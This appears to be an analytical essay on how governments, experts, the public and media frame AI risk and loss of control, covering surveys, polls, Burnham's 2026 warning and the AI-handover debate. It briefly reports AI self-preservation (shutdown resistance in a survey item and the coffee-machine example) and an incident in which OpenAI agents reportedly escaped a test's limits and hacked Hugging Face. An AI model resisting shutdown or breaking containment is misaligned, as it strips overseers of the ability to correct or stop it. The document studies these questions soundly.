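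Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, studied how governments used the vocabulary of safety by mapping which terms appear close together in official texts from 2023 to 2025. In the EU's texts, the central terms are about high-risk systems and the procedures for certifying them. The American texts connect risk with sectors such as education, employment and finance. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, appears near "stability", and the most influential terms are about generated content and how to label it.

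All three governments had turned the worry into routine administration, which counts against the fear that security language always leads to emergency rule. However, a collection with so many regulations was bound to contain a lot of routine. Guo and Zhang's findings also suggest a problem for negotiators, since two delegations could both promise "AI safety" while one meant a reliable product and the other a stable society. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments aren't really regulating the same thing. That seems too strong, since Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on human control of nuclear weapons. Governments may find it easier to agree on a narrow danger than on a general one.

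Higher spending on safety wouldn't prove that a warning had worked either. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews a mathematical model of technology races in which investment in safety can increase the total risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

The American and Chinese talks of 2026 are probably the best natural test available. The most useful documents would be each delegation's instructions, which might show whether its government feared losing control of AI more than losing to the other side, but governments usually keep such papers secret for decades.

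## What specialists and the public say in surveys, and how politicians put it

When researchers ask specialists and voters what they fear about AI, the answers depend a great deal on who replies and how the question is worded.

### What odds do specialists give?

AI researchers often talk about p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects some well-known estimates, from 0% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned 10–25%, though in early 2025 their companies were developing AI as fast as ever.

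These figures show how widely famous people's estimates vary, but not what specialists in general believe. They come from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI. The list draws on separate public statements rather than answers to a single question, so one speaker may mean extinction within ten years and another any permanent disaster at any date. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a post in which LeCun put the figure below 1%. Rounding that to zero would hide a risk that could still be too high to accept.

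In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events, to estimate the odds of human extinction by 2100. The experts thought extinction from AI much more likely than the superforecasters did, and months of exchanging arguments did little to narrow the gap.

It isn't obvious which group to believe. The superforecasters had built their track record on questions that were settled fairly soon, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. The experts knew more about AI, but people who already find AI frightening are more likely to choose a career studying its risks.

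### Tools or agents?

To find out why specialists disagree so much, Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the statements are most relevant here.

| Statement, slightly shortened | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
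|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

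Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, a view Field calls AI as a "controllable tool". The last two statements form the second cluster, the view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent". Harari draws nearly the same distinction, but he applies it to today's systems, while Field asked mostly about future ones.

The camps are looser than their names suggest. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25 squared). The groups hardly differ on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself but differ much more on whether people could switch it off anyway, so the second question looks like the more important point of disagreement.

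The last statement is probably popular partly because of its wording. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought those risks overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and keeps reading that it is 50% could sensibly do so. But a campaigner could accurately quote the 77% and a sceptic the 43% from the same survey.

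Self-selection could matter even more, because about 90% of the people Field emailed didn't reply. If 30% of the 1,090 people emailed (327) were seriously worried about AI, and 20% of them replied compared with 6% of everyone else, Field would have heard from about 65 worried people and 46 others. That adds up to the 111 replies Field got, but 59% of them would be from worried people, nearly twice the share among everyone emailed. Nobody knows whether the reply rates differed this much, but Field acknowledges that interested people may have been more likely to respond. The safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, came mostly from a fellowship programme that also funded the study. There were at most ten of them, so their averages are only a rough guide.

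Field attributes the disagreement to many sceptics not knowing the arguments. Only 15% of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought that people can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea behind the coffee-fetching machine that resists being switched off. According to the abstract, 21% had heard of it, but in the results 21% is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. Others had heard of it or knew a little about it, so ignorance of it was less common than the abstract implies.

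People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so knowing the vocabulary may not be what makes them worry. In a small experiment in Field's survey, each participant read one of four texts, assigned at random, including an excerpt on alignment by Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A short excerpt is also a weak test of what a year's reading would do.

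None of Field's nine statements mentions war or weapons. One participant raised the subject unprompted, writing that the main misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than slow structural harms, such as autonomous weapons leading to more military confrontation. Someone with that view might well agree that the risk from rogue AI is overstated but still fear catastrophe as much as anyone, and Field's averages would make them look like a sceptic.

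### What worries the public, and what moves it

Ordinary Americans seem at least as uneasy as the specialists. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 US adults, published in October 2026. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about as many said the same of protecting workers, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China.

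Competition with China received a low rating, even though politicians often use China to justify moving fast. The high rating for human control is harder to interpret. Hardly anyone would say keeping a machine under control is unimportant, and respondents may have been thinking of anything from killer robots to a chatbot that denies an insurance claim. They could also call every goal very important without having to choose between them.

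In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four short messages about AI and asked which message in each set was most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). The sets drew on 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

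The abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", which slightly overstates the result, since it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method also only ranks messages against one another, so a message can finish last and still persuade a lot of people. With three messages per theme, one badly written message can lower the whole theme's average. This happened with mental health, where a message about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality scored so poorly that the theme's average fell well below the other two messages' scores.

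Participants also did not have to sign a real petition. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to them as a political issue, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs may therefore beat other messages in an on-screen comparison without getting anyone to write to a politician.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives. They admit they haven't tested these explanations for AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did influence public opinion, which is a possible counterexample. They reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That is plausible, and it suggests warnings about AI might become more persuasive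 after a serious incident.

Despite the low score, many people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several polls in which about 60% said so. A similar share, 57%, were concerned about AI's effect on jobs in a June 2025 survey of five countries by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works. But when respondents to that survey named important problems without prompting, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment. Many people will say they worry about losing control of AI if a pollster raises it, and then not think about it again for months.

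Polls rarely separate military AI from loss of control. The Seismic survey comes closest, but only for one group, a fairly affluent and politically active segment called "World Guardians". In this group, 57% were worried about AI making decisions in warfare and 54% about AI making decisions in politics. In the message test, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. A campaign about AI and war could therefore appeal to quite different audiences depending on whether it focused on machines giving orders or terrorists getting weapons.

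Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, and they hope that independent audits, safety tests before release and other rules prompted by everyday harms would also protect against catastrophic ones. Such rules could work for dangerous commercial products but seem less likely to help with military AI, since a law prompted by worries about chatbots and children would probably exempt the armed forces, as the EU's AI Act does.

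The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments to test the complaint that existential warnings about AI distract people from its present harms. People who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. Warnings could still crowd out other issues in a parliament, where time is limited, but an experiment on headlines can't measure that.

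### What Burnham meant by control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He relied on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by the institute's directors, so readers can compare his version with the specialists'.

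The directors wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes them as adding that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham read the sentence that included the uncertainty to the MPs, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The official press release, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), omits that uncertainty. Officials wrote in it that AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected", and quoted Burnham's principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

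The press release uses "control" in two senses. When Burnham speaks of systems that "could build themselves without human control", he means that people would do little or none of the research. When he wants humans to "retain control", he presumably means that they should be able to correct or stop a system. People can lose either kind of control without losing the other, since a company could let AI run every experiment and still be able to cut the power, or have engineers write every line of a system that they then can't steer. Automating the research makes it more likely that people will lose the second kind, because they check less of the work.

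Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on four "guardrails" in a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, and the first is the closest he comes to a definition. It requires that AI do "what we want", and that people can notice when it goes wrong and intervene. The second requirement is close to the Singapore Consensus, whose glossary defines control as monitoring a system and intervening where needed. The first requirement is vaguer, because "we" could mean a user, a government or the G20, and they often want different things.

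Burnham's warning leaves out most of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires for a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, whereas Burnham's principle doesn't distinguish a permanent loss from a temporary one. If the principle is taken literally, OpenAI broke it in July, when its agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Bengio and colleagues also require a harmful tendency and an environment that gives the system an opportunity to cause harm, but Burnham mentioned only a growing capability. His claim that the world is "approaching" a tipping point could mean that it is one year away or twenty.

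A prime minister can't list the conditions in every speech, and the uncertainty isn't a reason to wait, because the directors warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only once it was under way. But the missing details will matter when diplomats write the compact, because a country can't show that it "always" keeps control until someone has defined what counts as losing it.

A cyberattack had just forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and Burnham said that its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were continuing. (Self reports that Burnham "confirmed" this, but gives the more cautious wording further down.) If he was right, the attackers probably had control of their AI, so this was an example of misuse rather than loss of control. The fourth guardrail covers misuse by promising to keep AI away from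 "bad actors". None of the four guardrails mentions armed forces.

Burnham's talk of a line in the sand was a securitizing move, but the measures he announced were fairly ordinary. They included a cabinet committee, proposed international standards, reviews of cyber defences and a bill that was already on its way. He also told the MPs that it was not "all doom" and that he didn't want to be alarmist.

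Hours before Burnham called for global standards at the UN General Assembly, Donald Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, was more precise than either, and raised questions that officials can answer without first agreeing on how likely extinction is. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to the AI minister dated 4 September, she asked what reporting rules applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, what the government was doing about systems that bypass containment, and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient.

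### The quarrel over handing decisions to machines

Burnham assumed that people want to stay in control. Five days earlier, Mills (2026) had reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some of Anthropic's employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. They argue that once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it is hard to justify driving yourself. Similarly, once AI prevents disasters better than any person can, they think refusing to hand over authority would be irrational or even wrong.

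Rival executives objected without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the proposal for deterrence by sabotage and now leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, objected on religious grounds, saying that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". His objection is about whether people have any right to give control away, rather than whether they can keep it, so no safety test could resolve it.

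The Axios headline was about surrendering "free will", a stronger phrase than the article supports. Most of the article's examples concern who makes a particular decision, such as how to run a laboratory or respond in a life-critical emergency. Dario Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender free will, but Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei opposes letting AI govern people but often supports letting it finish a task such as designing a cancer drug.

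Amodei's distinction is useful but weaker than it sounds, because delegating enough tasks can amount to delegating government. If AI systems assess every tax return, benefit claim and request for bail, they decide much of what a state does to its citizens, even though parliament still passes the laws. The air-defence officers in the earlier example also delegated only a task. Castro quotes Harari on where this could lead: in five, ten or twenty years, people may "have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science.

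People can voluntarily hand a task to AI and still keep control, just as a passenger in a self-driving car keeps control if they can take back the wheel. The handover becomes a passive loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*'s sense when human oversight stops having any effect, perhaps because people have forgotten how to do the task. Neither side in the quarrel said much about this. Wang and Altman didn't specify which delegations would amount to a handover, and the self-driving analogy, which shows that a machine can be better at a job, doesn't show that people could take the job back.

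The military example in Mills's first article is the most difficult one for Amodei. In February he said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed "for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first. The same month, he refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. These positions are consistent because he thought the technology wasn't reliable enough yet. But Bob Work had set the same condition for American autonomous weapons years before, and if each side will deploy them once the other does, a false report about an enemy's weapons could be enough to trigger deployment.

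Amodei accused his rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" while building much the same products as everyone else. That seems fair, since all these companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. He also had a commercial interest in the argument, as Anthropic had gone public only the week before. Amodei said he would restrict some kinds of AI, including AI that develops more powerful AI without enough human supervision. Altman has also warned of systems making decisions that people no longer understand or control, so the two may disagree less about the danger than the headlines suggested.

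### How two outlets reported the Safety Report

Most people will learn what specialists think from journalists, if at all. Two technology publications covered the *International AI Safety Report 2026* when it came out in February. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) led with uncertainty. *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), from the German site heise online, said in its headline that existing safety practices are insufficient.

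The headline goes further than the text it summarises. In a passage that Computer Weekly quotes, Bengio and colleagues write that it is "unclear" whether current safeguards will work well enough for more capable systems, but they don't say that the safeguards will fail. Heise online also wrote that the *International AI Safety Report* "calls for" measures such as tools to detect AI-generated content, although the report makes no policy recommendations. The English version of the Heise article is a translation made with technical assistance, which may explain some of the wording.

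Computer Weekly kept the most important judgement about loss of control, which was that AI systems weren't yet capable of causing it and that nobody could say when they would be. Heise online reported only that the risk "still exists", which a reader could take to mean either that the danger was already present or that it was small and shrinking.

| Text | Meaning of loss of control | Conditions | How close is it? | Can people regain control? |
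|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI operates outside anyone's control | Capability, harmful tendency and opportunity | Beyond the systems of the time | Only at extreme cost, or not at all |
| Computer Weekly | Undefined | None given | Not yet possible, date unknown | Not discussed |
| heise online | Undefined | None given | The risk "still exists" | Not discussed |
| Prime Minister's Office | Undefined, but control includes being able to step in | AI that improves itself | "Approaching" a tipping point | Not discussed |

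Neither article is sensational, and both gave more space to jobs, unreliable answers and people's growing dependence on AI than to machines escaping control. This reflects the range of the original fairly well. Computer Weekly made a small mistake by listing the environment among the subjects covered, since the 2026 edition dropped it. Neither outlet mentioned war, but the original has no chapter on military use either.
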